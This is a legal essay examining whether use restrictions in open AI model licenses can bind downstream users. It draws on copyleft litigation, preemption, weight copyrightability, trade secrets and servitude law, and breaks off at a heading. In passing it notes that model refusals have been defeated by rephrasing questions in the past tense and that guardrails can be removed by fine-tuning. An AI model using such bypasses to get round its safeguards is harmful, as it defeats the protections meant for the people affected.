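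Judge Sandy Leal of the Orange County Superior Court rejected Vizio's preemption argument in December 2023. A contract claim survives preemption if it depends on an "extra element" that makes it different in kind from a claim over copying or distribution. Vizio relied on *Jacobsen* to argue that if supplying source code is a condition of the license, failing to supply it is infringement. Leal observed that copyright law restricts what people do with a work but gives nobody a right to receive its source code. The Conservancy wanted the code, which a copyright suit could not have given it. Leal followed *Versata* and a California case, *Artifex v. Hancom*, in which federal judges had found the same extra element in the GPL. On this view, if a source code offer is missing, a programmer can claim infringement and a customer can claim breach of contract.

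The harder question was whether the Conservancy was a beneficiary. Under California law, that depends on whether the outsider would in fact benefit from the contract, whether providing that benefit was a motivating purpose of the parties, and whether letting the outsider sue fits the contract's objectives and the parties' reasonable expectations. Vizio disputed only the last of these, warning that tens of thousands of customers might sue.

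Leal's reasoning in 2023 favored the Conservancy. She compared the programmers to a woman's estate in an old case. The woman's husband had promised her that he would leave money to her niece, but he didn't. The estate could have sued, but it would have paid all the costs while the niece got all the money. Programmers likewise gain little from forcing a manufacturer to send source code to its customers. But Leal ruled only that the question should go to trial. The German news site heise online overstated the ruling when it reported, in *TV Software*, that she had recognized buyers' right to sue.

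The Conservancy had also asked Leal, in a motion filed at the start of December 2023, to decide the point in its favor. She refused in March 2024. According to the Orange County Superior Court's ruling in *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2024), the Free Software Foundation's website said that only copyright owners could enforce the GPL, and the Conservancy's president had written something similar in 2012. Leal had excluded the Foundation's statements as hearsay a few months earlier, but this time she found them sufficient to create a real dispute about what the parties to a GPL contract would expect. She also noted that the Conservancy had not shown that Vizio failed to include a written offer of source code, which the license allows instead of the code itself. The Conservancy did win a final ruling that its claim was not preempted.

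The Conservancy then added a simpler argument, that it had a direct contract with Vizio because the television's menus offered source code on request and a Conservancy employee accepted the offer through customer support. Vizio (2025) objected that the Conservancy was changing its whole theory of the case after four years, with a trial approaching. On December 4, 2025, Leal issued a tentative ruling for the Conservancy, which the Conservancy announced in *Judge Issues Tentative Ruling in Favor of SFC* (2025). California judges use tentative rulings to show how they are leaning before a hearing. In February 2026, Leal instead sent the direct contract claim to trial along with the beneficiary claim, because the parties disagreed about who had asked for the code and when.

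Vizio won a ruling between those two. On December 23, 2025, the Orange County Superior Court held in *Software Freedom Conservancy, Inc. vs. Vizio, Inc* (2025) that GPLv2 does not require Vizio to let customers reinstall modified software on their televisions while keeping the televisions working. The license defines source code to include the scripts that control installation, but Leal read this as helping people reuse the code elsewhere. She reasoned that the drafters could easily have written a broader requirement if they had wanted one. The Conservancy replied, in *Judge in Vizio Case Rules on Issue Irrelevant to Rights Under Copyleft* (2025), that it had never claimed a right to a fully functioning television after modification. Leal refused to infer an additional duty from the license's general purpose, and a judge might be just as reluctant to infer a duty to test a model from a safety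 license's preamble about responsible AI.

The trial was due to start in January 2026, but another jury trial before the same judge overran (Kühn, 2026, *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice*). *A TV Open-Source Trial Could Shape Whether Car Owners Can Demand Dashboard* (Washington, 2026) reports the new dates as August 10 to 19. No verdict appears to have been reported by early December 2026, so it remains uncertain whether a buyer can enforce the GPL. Baker Botts also expects the Conservancy to have trouble proving a financial loss, although a court could order Vizio to supply the code instead of paying damages.

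### Could the public enforce a safety term?

A win for the Conservancy would give some support to people who want to enforce a model license without being a party to it. Suppose someone accepts BigScience's license, which bans impersonating people without their consent, and then uses the model to make a deepfake of a woman who has never heard of the license. Under Leal's reasoning, preemption should not be a serious obstacle, because her complaint is about impersonation and not about copying the model. She plainly benefits from the ban, and protecting people like her seems to be one of its purposes. Unlike the Conservancy, she also has a personal injury for which a court could award damages.

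The hard part for her would be showing that her suit fits the parties' expectations. The GPL is fairly specific about whom it benefits. It requires distributors to give recipients the source code, or to offer it to "any third party". A ban on harmful use protects almost everyone, and a judge may doubt that the developer meant to let almost everyone sue. A developer could reduce this doubt by stating in the license that anyone harmed by a prohibited use may enforce the ban.

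That sentence might lead companies to choose another model. The law firm Orrick, in *Open Source Software Licenses* (2023), warned that a ruling for the Conservancy would expose companies to more lawsuits and higher defense costs. The GPL at least requires something fairly definite, whereas a term as vague as BigScience's ban on harm based on predicted personality could expose a company to unpredictable claims from strangers.

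Third-party beneficiaries also need a contract to enforce. If the deepfake's maker got the model from C under C's permissive license, there may be no contract containing the ban. The *Vizio* theory lets more people sue B, but it does not bind D to A's terms.

The closest counterpart to the Conservancy's claim would be a duty to hand something over, such as a license term requiring anyone who distributes a modified model to give its safety test results to anyone who asks. A member of the public could then request a specific document, see whether it arrived, and ask a court to order its release if it didn't. This duty would be far more demanding than supplying code that already exists, because the distributor would have to run the tests first.

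### Adding restrictions to a copyleft license

A developer who wants copyleft's direct licensing and a list of banned uses might add the list to an existing copyleft license. The database company Neo4j tried something similar. It published a version of its database under the Affero GPL (AGPL), a GPL variant that also covers software offered over a network, and added the Commons Clause, which restricts selling the software.

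Section 10 of the AGPL forbids imposing a "further restriction," and Section 7 allows a recipient to remove one from the program. John Mark Suhy, who ran a software company called PureThink, and others relied on Section 7 to treat the Commons Clause as removable. They promoted a version of Neo4j's database called ONgDB as free and open source, and Neo4j sued them.

The trial court sided with Neo4j. The AGPL defines "you" as the person receiving the license, so the court read the provisions as restricting recipients and not the copyright owner. It reasoned that a different reading would limit Neo4j's right to license its own work as it chose, in a passage quoted in the Open Source Initiative's *User beware*. The Ninth Circuit agreed in 2022, holding that Section 7 lets recipients remove only restrictions that an earlier recipient added. Mitchell (2022) pointed out that the decision was unpublished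 and set no precedent. In *Neo4j, Inc. v. PureThink, LLC et al* (2023), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described Section 10 as giving each recipient a license from the "original licensors".

Suhy's side appealed again (No. 24-5538). The Software Freedom Conservancy argued in an amicus brief that recipients may remove further restrictions even when the original licensor added them (*SFC Files Amicus Brief in Support of Users' Rights under AGPLv3§7*, 2025). The Free Software Foundation (2025) filed its own brief in March to correct what it considered Neo4j's misstatements about the license. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have decided the appeal by early December 2026.

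The trial court was right that an owner can choose its own terms, but that does not settle the case. Neo4j chose terms that included both a restriction and permission to remove further restrictions, and the dispute is about whether that permission applies to the restriction.

The answer determines who can add a safety term that recipients can't remove. On the trial court's reading, if A releases a model under the AGPL with a weapons ban attached, C can't remove the ban. But if A releases the model under the plain AGPL and B adds the ban to its fine-tuned version, C can remove it. If the Conservancy's view prevails, C can remove the ban in both cases. A developer can avoid the question by writing its own license without the removal clause, as in the use-restricted model licenses.

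### Why copyleft is easier to enforce

Copyleft's main duties begin when someone distributes the software. A company can modify a GPLv2 program and use it privately without owing anybody the source code. The license expressly excludes activities other than copying, distribution and modification from its scope. It therefore doesn't cover private misuse, but its duties are tied to acts that copyright already controls and that outsiders can often see. OpenRAIL's pass-on clause has a similar trigger, but OpenRAIL's use restrictions apply to what people do with the model afterward, often in private.

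Breaches of copyleft are also easier to find than misuse of a model. The Conservancy could buy a television in a shop and inspect its software. According to the 2024 ruling, one file on it carried a notice that the program was under GPLv2. The Conservancy could then request the source code and check whether it was complete. However, Orrick notes that companies' use of open source code can be hard to spot, though AI tools that take programs apart may help. heise online also points out that if a television accepts no outside software, its owner may be unable to confirm that the code Vizio supplies is the code the television runs. Still, the investigator has a product to examine, whereas a group that runs a model on its own computers to plan an attack need not sell or publish anything.

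Finally, copyleft has a community willing to enforce it in court. In September 2007 the Software Freedom Law Center brought the first US lawsuit to enforce the GPL, against Monsoon Multimedia, over a device for watching television remotely. The open source news site FOSS Force reports that Monsoon settled within about a month. It agreed to publish the source code, appoint a compliance officer, tell customers about their rights and pay an undisclosed sum. Suits against other companies, including Verizon, ended in similar settlements. Gingrich, the Conservancy's director of compliance, has also described a suit like the one against Vizio, brought by a customer of the router maker AVM. More recently the Conservancy raised about $250,000 from donors and used part of it to hire a full-time litigator.

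These groups enforce copyleft on principle, but winning also gets them source code they can use and share, which is still useful to other programmers even when it is released late. A court order against someone who misused a model may prevent a repeat, but it gives the people who paid for the lawsuit nothing comparable.

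## Whether model weights carry a legal right that terms can attach to

Copyleft binds D only because A owns a copyright. If A has no copyright in its model's weights, D needs no permission to copy them, so A can't enforce its terms by withholding permission. Henderson and Lemley think most AI developers are in that position. No US court appears to have decided whether weights are copyrightable by early December 2026. In August, *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) found no settled precedent and considered weights unlikely to qualify for copyright.

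### The argument that nobody owns the weights

Henderson and Lemley start from the rule that US copyright protects only what a human author creates. In 2023 the US Copyright Office applied that rule to AI-generated material. The Office refuses to register a poem that a chatbot produces when asked for one about copyright law in the style of Shakespeare, because the chatbot determines the rhymes, the words and the structure. It compared the user to someone instructing a commissioned artist. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington confirmed that a work needs a human author. The owner of the picture in that case had named his AI system as its only creator.

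Their next premise is that a developer has no more control over the weights than the user has over the poem. The developer chooses the data and the training method, and an automated process then sets billions of numbers. A developer who wants a model with a particular political outlook can collect texts that express it and train on them until the model's answers change, but does not choose the individual numbers. Researchers can edit some narrow behaviors directly, as Henderson and Lemley acknowledge, but most of what a model does comes from automated training.

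The US Copyright Act does not protect procedures, processes, systems or methods of operation, however someone writes them down. Weights determine how a computer turns an input into an output, so they look like a method of operation. If they are one, copyright would not cover them even if a person had chosen every number.

Compiled software is also a long string of numbers that nobody reads and that exists to make a machine work, yet copying it has been infringement in the United States since the 1980s. Henderson and Lemley reply to this objection that a compiler translates source code a programmer wrote, whereas weights are not a translation of anything a person wrote.

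Others put more emphasis on the developer's choices. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) leaves open whether choosing the data, algorithms and parameters is enough to make someone an author. In *Copyright-Related Legal Considerations for Large Language Model Weights*, a master's thesis from Taiwan, Chang (2025) argues that weights are original expression and could count as literary works under US law, and that fine-tuned weights may be derivative works of the weights they started from. On that view, the original developer's copyright would extend to versions that others fine-tune, and copyleft's method could work for AI.

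Developers' best argument for copyright in weights is an analogy to photography. A camera records light automatically, but courts have treated photographers as authors since the nineteenth century because they choose the subject, pose and lighting. A developer also makes many choices before the automatic process of training begins. But a photographer can usually predict roughly what the picture will look like, whereas nobody can predict the weights or, for the most part, explain them afterward.

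Developers have a better answer to the premise that function dictates the weights, because two training runs that start from different random numbers can produce different weights that work about equally well. But those differences come from chance, not from anyone's creative choice, so developers would still have to show authorship. If a court ever finds copyright in weights, it will probably do so by taking a generous view of who counts as an author.

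Meta came close to testing whether copyright protects model weights in March 2023, when it sent copyright takedown notices to unofficial sites hosting its first Llama model. According to Henderson and Lemley, it gave up as copies spread and recipients began to contest the notices.

### Data, code and memorized text

A developer might instead claim rights in something connected to the weights, such as the training dataset. US law has no general right in databases, but it protects a compilation if someone selected or arranged its contents creatively. Henderson and Lemley doubt that automatically collecting and filtering much of the internet is creative enough. Even a copyright in the selection would not obviously extend to the weights, since a model does not reproduce the selection.

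The software that runs the model is a more promising basis for terms, because people write it and copyright generally covers it. But D can avoid those terms by running the weights with somebody else's software. If A deliberately made its weights incompatible with other programs, Henderson and Lemley expect that users would write a compatible one. They think this would be lawful under *Google v. Oracle* (2021), a Supreme Court decision on reusing a software interface.

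They also consider a trick in which a developer writes some text, trains the model until it memorizes the text, and then argues that anyone who copies the weights copies the text. They find this technically dubious and think developers would avoid it anyway, because authors suing AI companies make much the same argument about their own books.

Those authors have had some success. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) explains that if a model contains a copy of a protected work in the legal sense, downloading the weights is direct infringement. The Copyright Office took the view in 2025 that anything contained in a model's weights is a fixed copy, though it cited no case. In November 2025 a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained song lyrics, while the High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs.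 The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright* describes the two rulings as directly contradictory. The London case was on appeal in February 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *World Map Copyright Cases* (2026).

These cases concern other people's works inside a model and do not decide who owns the model. Under them, a songwriter whose lyrics are in the weights might be able to sue D for downloading the weights, even without a contract, while A, which trained the model, could not. But the songwriter has no particular reason to use that claim to stop D from designing weapons.

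### Europe, Britain and China

A 1996 European Union directive protects a database if its maker invested substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting the contents, even if the database is not creative. The United States has no equivalent right. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* argues that weights are hard to protect by copyright because their function dictates their form, but that the EU database right could cover them.

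The first requirement for a database is a collection of independent items, arranged methodically, that people can access one by one. The EU's Court of Justice has held that a topographical map can be a database, and that the test is whether the extracted information has value for someone interested in it. A single weight means nothing to a human reader, but according to the article, weights can still meet this test. That seems generous, because one weight on its own has hardly any value even to an engineer.

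The investment requirement is harder to satisfy. In a case about horse-racing data, the Court of Justice held that only money spent on finding and collecting existing material counts, not money spent on creating new material. Training looks like creation, but the article argues that it organizes existing material, because weights represent information already present in the training data. A court could accept this argument, but it would then have to accept that a model is mainly a reorganized version of other people's texts, a claim developers have good reasons to avoid making.

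If the argument succeeded, A would have a right against D that did not depend on any agreement. The right lasts fifteen years, a substantial new investment can renew it, and it would extend to a modified model that still used a substantial part of the original. But only individuals and companies based in the EU can hold it, which excludes Meta, an American company.

Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 has an unusual rule that if a computer generates a literary or artistic work without a human author, the person who made the necessary arrangements counts as its author. A model's developer fits that description well, but would still have to show that a file of weights is a literary work and that it is original. Originality is difficult to show because courts now tend to define it by a human author's own choices. In December 2024 the British government proposed abolishing the rule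 unless it received evidence that the rule was useful.

The clearest ruling on ownership comes from China. In June 2020 Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok, launched a filter that turned users' faces into cartoon characters, using a model it had trained on artists' drawings. Seven weeks later a company called Yiruike launched a very similar filter, and Douyin sued. The two models were nearly identical in places, and Yiruike could not show that it had developed its own. On March 31, 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin on appeal. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that the court protected the model's architecture and parameters under the Anti-Unfair Competition Law but not under copyright law.

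In September 2025 China's Supreme People's Court included the decision in a list of typical cases, which it publishes to encourage consistent rulings. According to China IP Law Update's *China’s Supreme People’s Court Releases Typical Cases of Unfair Competition in 2025*, the judges emphasized Douyin's investment, Yiruike's savings and the overlap between their users. This reasoning helps a developer against a rival with which it has no contract. It would be much less useful against a student or a criminal group, because neither takes customers from the developer. A company that lets anyone download its model would also find it harder to claim that copying was unfair.

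### Contract without copyright

If A owns nothing in the weights, it can still argue that B made a promise, but B must actually have agreed to the terms. Henderson and Lemley note that US courts generally enforce terms that users accept by clicking a button, as people must do to download Llama from Meta's official repository. Courts are less willing to enforce terms that are only posted on a website.

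The larger obstacle is preemption. The federal Copyright Act displaces state-law rights equivalent to copyright, and US courts disagree about when a contract creates such a right. Preemption can apply even if weights have no copyright. Courts have generally held that the Act also displaces state claims over facts and other unprotected material, since Congress left such material free for the public to use.

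*ProCD* is the most helpful precedent for developers. The Seventh Circuit assumed that the telephone listings Zeidenberg resold had no copyright, which makes the case fairly similar to a dispute over weights, but it still enforced the license. It reasoned that a simple two-party contract is not equivalent to copyright, because copyright binds everyone and a contract binds only its parties. Many courts have followed the decision.

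The Second Circuit, whose territory includes New York, held in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022) that the Copyright Act preempted a claim for breach of a website's terms of use. Genius, a website where fans transcribe song lyrics, accused Google of copying its transcriptions through an intermediary and showing them in search results. Genius did not own the lyrics, so it sued under its terms of use. The court found the claim preempted because Genius was trying to control copying by contract.

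A judge can also find that a contract conflicts with the purposes of copyright law, even if it does not create a right equivalent to copyright. The *ProCD* opinion did not address this possibility. Judge William Alsup, in California, relied on such a conflict in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024). Bright Data had copied public posts from the social network X and sold them. X sued under its terms of use, although its users owned the posts and had given it only a nonexclusive license.

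Alsup thought X was trying to create a private copyright system. X wanted to exclude others from posts it did not own, prevent uses that copyright law might permit as fair use, and control facts, such as usernames, that Congress had left free for anyone to use. He distinguished a negotiated contract between two sophisticated companies from "a massive regime of adhesive terms" affecting hundreds of millions of people. A popular model's license looks more like the adhesive terms.

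The decision is not settled law, and no appeals court appears to have reviewed its reasoning as of early December 2026. Law professor Guy Rub welcomed it in *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We’ve Been Waiting For* on Eric Goldman's blog, but pointed out that Alsup's approach let the judge avoid many Ninth Circuit rulings against preempting contract claims. In November 2024 Alsup allowed X to continue with claims that scraping had impaired its servers, but MediaPost's *X Corp. Can Revive Scraping Battle With Bright Data, Judge Rules* reports that he again rejected the claims over copying and selling posts.

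Judge Trina Thompson, in the same federal district, reached a different result on March 30, 2026. Reddit had sued Anthropic in California state court for allegedly scraping its users' posts to train Claude, and Anthropic moved the case to federal court, arguing that Reddit's claims were really copyright claims. Thompson sent it back. Crowell's *State Tort and Contract Claims Not Preempted by Federal Copyright Act* (2026) explains that she found Reddit's user agreement imposed duties beyond those of copyright law, including limits on commercial scraping. She applied the "extra element" test that Judge Leal used in *Vizio*, which determines whether a contract right is equivalent to copyright. Her ruling therefore does not answer Alsup's objection that such a contract may conflict with copyright's purposes.

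Vizio might raise that objection too. A post on Heather Meeker's blog, *Data Scraping Opinion Implications for AI and Open Source Copyright Issues* (2024), suggested that Alsup's reasoning could give Vizio grounds for an appeal.

The Reddit case also shows why AI companies may hesitate to enforce their own terms. Anthropic restricts what people may do with Claude, yet it argued that federal law displaced Reddit's restrictions on the use of its posts. Henderson and Lemley predicted this conflict of interest. Developers that train on scraped data benefit when courts refuse to enforce website terms, and a lawsuit over a model license could produce a precedent that helps the websites suing them. In 2025, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court over a responsible-use term, even though people widely used open image models to make sexual images of others without their consent.

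### Bans on misuse and bans on competition

Henderson and Lemley expect bans on using a model's outputs to train a competitor to be the terms most vulnerable to preemption. Such a ban controls copying, as Genius's terms did, and the developer usually disclaims any copyright in the outputs. The developer has often trained its own model on other people's work and defended this as fair use, so it would be asking a court to deny competitors the freedom it claims for itself. Courts also have antitrust reasons to distrust an agreement not to compete.

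A ban on impersonating people or writing malicious code is different because it targets harm rather than copying. Suppose a group uses a chatbot to write disinformation and posts it under false names. The group copies the chatbot's text, but the developer would object to the deception. A court could treat the deception as the extra element that saves the contract claim. Alsup himself said that copyright law should not displace privacy laws, and Henderson and Lemley think judges should treat genuine safety terms similarly.

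They do not expect every term labeled "responsible use" to survive. The image company Midjourney once threatened to collect money from users whose infringement of other people's intellectual property cost it money, which comes close to a private copyright claim. Vague terms will also be less likely to survive than specific ones, and if other courts adopt Alsup's approach, even good safety terms could fail.

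A developer loses money when a competitor trains on its outputs, but may lose nothing when a stranger uses its model for fraud. Henderson and Lemley therefore think companies are more likely to sue over competition, where their contracts are weakest, than over misuse.

For A's license, preemption roughly reverses the results that copyright would give. If someone republished the model without the pass-on clause, the copying and distribution involved would help an infringement claim. In a contract case, they would make the clause look equivalent to copyright and so more vulnerable to preemption. The weapons ban is more likely to survive because it limits use.

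A has a reply in California, where Leal held that the duty to hand over source code went beyond copyright. A pass-on clause also requires B to act, by giving the next recipient the terms. But B owes that duty only when it distributes the model, and the clause exists to control later distribution. A judge following *Genius* might see little difference between requiring these terms and forbidding distribution without them.

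### Why the contract stops before D

A's contract with B, even if fully enforceable, does not help A against D, and *ProCD* makes this limit hard to avoid. The Seventh Circuit upheld the license in that case because a contract does not bind strangers. If A's terms automatically bound everyone who came across the weights, they would have the feature of copyright that the court said contracts lack, and they would look more like the private system that Alsup rejected.

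A person can know that terms exist without accepting them. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), another scraping case, a California federal judge held that Meta's terms did not prevent Bright Data from collecting public information without logging in. D's position is similar if D gets the model from a page that does not require D to accept A's license. Henderson and Lemley found that third parties often offer open models without asking users to agree to any terms.

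Software companies partly solve this problem by having the program display the license terms, as ProCD did. Someone who bought its discs secondhand might have seen the terms when running the program. Weights cannot display anything by themselves. A could distribute them with a program that asks each user to accept the license, but C could upload the weights without that program, and D could run them with a different one. A also cannot attach a servitude to the weights without a property right in them.

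A might try other legal theories, such as unjust enrichment or unfair competition, but Henderson and Lemley expect these to face the same preemption problem when the complaint is about copying.

### Laws against hacking and breaking digital locks

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical measures that control access to copyrighted works. It offers A little, because the weights may not be copyrighted and an open-weight developer doesn't restrict access to them. A could argue that a model's refusals are an access control, but Henderson and Lemley note that users have defeated some refusals by putting the question in the past tense. In 2024 the Copyright Office said that evading a model's guardrails, or removing them by fine-tuning, is not circumvention. A New York judge also decided in December 2025 that ignoring a website's robots.txt file, which site operators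 use to ask automated programs to stay away, does not violate the circumvention rules, according to *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* on Barry Sookman's blog.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, punishes unauthorized access to computers. For years companies used it against people who broke a website's rules. The Supreme Court largely ended that practice in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which held that a person allowed to access information does not violate the law by using it for a forbidden purpose. Someone who removes a safety filter from model weights on their own computer already has access to all of the weights.

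On August 4, 2026, the Ninth Circuit further narrowed the reach of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in a dispute over Perplexity's shopping agent. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the judges held that when a customer sends the agent to Amazon's site, the customer accesses Amazon's computers and Perplexity does not. The CFAA still matters to a developer that keeps its weights private, because breaking into its servers to steal them would clearly violate the act. But the act only prohibits the break-in and does not attach a use restriction to the stolen file.

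### Trade secrets and unreleased weights

Trade secret law can protect weights in ways that contract cannot, but only while they are secret, which excludes weights that anyone may download. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, information can be a trade secret if it has economic value because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. This test does not require a human author, so the weights of a closed model can meet it.

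Suppose A keeps a model private and lends the weights to a research laboratory. The laboratory agrees to keep them confidential and to use them only for medical research. One of its employees gives the file to a company, G, which has never dealt with A. Although G agreed to nothing, it is liable if it uses the weights without A's consent when it knows, or has reason to know, that they came from someone with a duty to keep them secret or limit their use.

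Liability under the Act depends on what G knew when it used the secret, not only when it acquired it. If G received the file innocently, A can send a letter explaining where the file came from, and G's later use may then be unlawful. A court can order G to stop and can award damages. A similar letter to D about a published model would have no effect under trade secret law, because the model is no longer secret.

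Chinese courts have enforced this kind of liability against companies that obtained secrets through former employees. China IP Law Update describes a case brought by a New Zealand diagnostics company over its process for purifying a protein. After leaving the company, a man named Sun passed the process to a Wuhan business in which he was the majority shareholder. Sun owed the confidentiality duty, but the courts ordered both him and the business to stop and to pay 1.8 million yuan. In a second case, over industrial compressors, the Supreme People's Court ordered two companies and their founders to pay about 166 million yuan.

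A leak can end this protection for everyone. In 2004 a California appeals court refused to uphold an order against a man who had reposted a program for decrypting DVDs, because the program had probably spread too widely by then to be a secret. A could still sue the person who leaked its weights, but it would have trouble stopping thousands of people from using copies they found online. Acting quickly therefore matters more than it would with land or a patent.

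Trade secret law also allows reverse engineering. If G imitates A's model by sending it questions and training on the answers, G may not have taken a secret. A's terms of service may forbid this, but Henderson and Lemley think a standard-form ban on lawful reverse engineering would face preemption too.

Finally, the right exists to protect A's business. A can consent to a dangerous use, and nobody harmed by that use can invoke A's secret to stop it. If A gives the laboratory a duty to test the model, G doesn't inherit that duty just by receiving the file. A can stop G from using the weights unless G agrees to do the testing, but only if A cares enough to insist.

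Even so, terms attached to closed weights may reach further than terms attached to open ones. A developer that gives its weights to ten vetted laboratories can require each one to promise to follow safety rules, and can sue a later holder who knew, or should have known, that the weights came from a breach. If it then publishes the weights, it keeps its contracts with people who accepted the license but loses the secrecy on which its claims against others depended. A developer that wants its safety terms to bind strangers therefore has a legal reason to share its model with fewer people, even though open release puts the model in strangers' hands.

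## Why restrictions run with land but rarely with goods

The contract between A and B does not bind D, and A may have no property right in the weights that would bind D without a contract. English judges closed a similar gap in land law in 1848. Sellers of tobacco, medicine and machines then tried for more than a century to get the same treatment for goods, but mostly failed.

### The garden in Leicester Square

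The High Court of Chancery's *Tulk v Moxhay* (1848) concerned the garden in the middle of Leicester Square in London. In 1808 Tulk, who owned the garden and several of the surrounding houses, sold the garden to Elms. Elms promised, for himself and later owners, to keep it open and free of buildings, to maintain it at his own expense, and to let Tulk's tenants have keys for a reasonable rent. The garden changed hands several times before Moxhay acquired it. His deed contained no such promise, but he admitted knowing about the 1808 one. When he claimed the right to build there, Tulk asked the court for an order to stop him.

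Moxhay's lawyer argued that Elms's promise did not bind later owners at common law, even if they knew about it. He had good authority in *Keppell v. Bailey* (1834), where Lord Brougham, then Lord Chancellor, had warned against letting owners invent new burdens and attach them to land on a whim, because buyers would hardly know what they were getting.

Lord Cottenham, the Lord Chancellor, ruled for Tulk in 1848. He thought the question was whether Moxhay could use the land in a way that he knew was inconsistent with the earlier contract, not whether the promise ran with the land at common law. He gave two reasons for stopping Moxhay. Land that nobody may build on costs less, so if Elms could buy it cheaply and resell it the next day without the restriction, he would keep the difference. And if later owners could ignore such promises, nobody could sell part of their land without the risk of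 making the rest worthless. The result is also fair to a later buyer who knows about the restriction, because they can offer a lower price.

The University of Minnesota Law Library's *Tulk v. Moxhay* credits the decision with saving the square. Estates Gazette disagrees, pointing out that both men died soon afterward and that arguments about the garden continued, beginning when Tulk's widow demanded repairs.

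### What it takes to bind the next landowner

A restriction of this kind, which lawyers call an equitable servitude, usually has to meet three requirements to bind a later owner. The original parties must have intended it to bind successors, as Elms showed by promising on behalf of later owners. The later owner must have had notice of it. It must also "touch and concern" the land, which roughly means that it must affect how people use the land, as a ban on building does. A promise to buy insurance from the seller's cousin would not meet this last requirement.

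In *The New Servitudes*, Van Houweling (2008) explains the practical value of requiring that a restriction "touch and concern" the land. A buyer who inspects a property is more likely to discover a restriction connected with its use. Such a restriction is also more likely to make sense to later owners, who may share the first owner's interest in a quiet neighborhood but probably not the first owner's preference for a particular insurer.

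English courts later narrowed the doctrine. According to the barrister Gasztowicz, they required the promise to restrict the use of land and to benefit land belonging to the person who received the promise. Neither requirement was part of Cottenham's reasoning, although both fit the facts. Elms had promised to maintain the garden as well as keep it open, but the court only ordered Moxhay not to change its use. The first requirement reflects a distrust, common to most legal systems, of duties to act that pass from owner to owner.

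Notice was easy to prove against Moxhay because he admitted it. A less honest buyer would have denied it, and England then had no recording system to settle the matter. Courts had therefore favored burdens that a buyer could see, such as a neighbor's path across a field, over those a buyer could not, such as a ban on building there.

In American states, a landowner files the restriction in public land records at a local office. The next buyer searches those records before paying, and the law generally treats the buyer as knowing whatever a proper search would have found. This works because land stays where it is, changes hands fairly rarely, and costs enough to justify the search.

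American courts kept many of the old English limits well into the twentieth century. In 2000 the American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of US law, dropped the touch and concern requirement from its summary of servitude law. It preferred to rely on land records for notice, reject restrictions that are spiteful or unreasonably restrain trade, and let courts end obsolete ones. It also accepted that someone who owns no land nearby can hold the benefit of a restriction, as charities with conservation easements do.

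### Courts refuse to do the same for goods

Ten years after *Tulk*, an English court of equity stated in *De Mattos v. Gibson* (1858), a dispute over a chartered ship, that the same principle applied to movable property as well as land. But in two decisions from 1904, which Van Houweling describes, English judges refused to apply it to ordinary goods. In *Taddy v. Sterious*, a tobacco company had put notices on its boxes, catalogs and invoices forbidding retailers to sell below a minimum price. In *McGruther v. Pitcher*, the maker of heel pads for shoes had printed a similar condition inside the lid of each box. Both manufacturers lost even though they had solved the notice problem and the tobacco retailer plainly knew the rule it was breaking. One of the judges in *McGruther* said, "You cannot in that way make conditions run with goods."

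The leading American case is *John D. Park & Sons v. Hartman* (1907), decided by the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court. Hartman made an unpatented medicine and wanted to control its retail price. He sold only to wholesalers who promised to supply approved retailers, who had to promise to charge his minimum price. This pass-on clause for medicine bottles failed in the same way as A's license. Park, a discount seller who had promised nothing, got the medicine from someone inside the chain and sold it for less, with full knowledge of the arrangement.

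Judge Horace Lurton held that a restriction on resale "cannot be annexed to a chattel so as to follow the article". (A chattel is a movable item of property.) This applied even to buyers who had notice of the restriction, and Lurton acknowledged that the rule was stricter than the one for land. He also rejected the idea that the wholesalers were Hartman's agents, because they had bought the medicine and, as its owners, could pass ownership to somebody else. In 1911 the Supreme Court ruled against a similar scheme in *Dr. Miles Medical Co. v. John D. Park & Sons*. It held that a manufacturer's control over later sales had to come from an agreement, not from having made the product.

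All of these restrictions kept prices up, so judges may have been objecting to price-fixing more than to conditions on goods in general. Zechariah Chafee, a Harvard law professor, thought this explained several of the American decisions. In *Equitable Servitudes on Chattels* (1928) he argued that the English courts had given no adequate reason for refusing to extend the land rule to goods, and he was fairly sympathetic to extending it. He was less sympathetic by the time he wrote *The Music Goes Round and Round* (1956). Few new cases had appeared, and he now thought the value of letting goods move freely gave courts more reason to hesitate over restrictions on goods than over those on land.

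A could reasonably argue that these cases do not apply to its weapons ban, because the ban does not fix prices. But the judges wrote much more broadly than they needed to if price was their only concern. Van Houweling considers it "at best ahistorical" to read the cases as only about competition.

A few courts have made exceptions. In *Nadell & Co. v. Grasso* (1959), which D'Onfro discusses, Nadell bought damaged containers of Kraft fruit salad after agreeing to repackage the contents, so that nobody would connect the damaged goods with Kraft. Nadell sold the containers to Grasso, who resold the fruit salad in them. A California appeals court held that the agreement could bind Grasso, reasoning that a manufacturer has a kind of property right in its product's good name.

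Another California court relied on *Nadell* in *Juarez v. Ward* (2023). Maira Juarez, a housekeeper, had won a judgment for unpaid wages against David Ward, who wrote *The Sting*, and she wanted to auction his Oscar statuette to collect. Ward had promised to offer the statuette to the Academy for $10 before selling it. The court enforced the restriction against Juarez, who knew about it, because open sales would reduce the award's prestige. D'Onfro worries that other debtors could similarly defeat their creditors by giving a friend the right to buy a valuable item cheaply. Apart from cases based on intellectual property, she found no other recent decision that openly enforced an equitable servitude on goods.

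### Patents, copyrights and exhaustion

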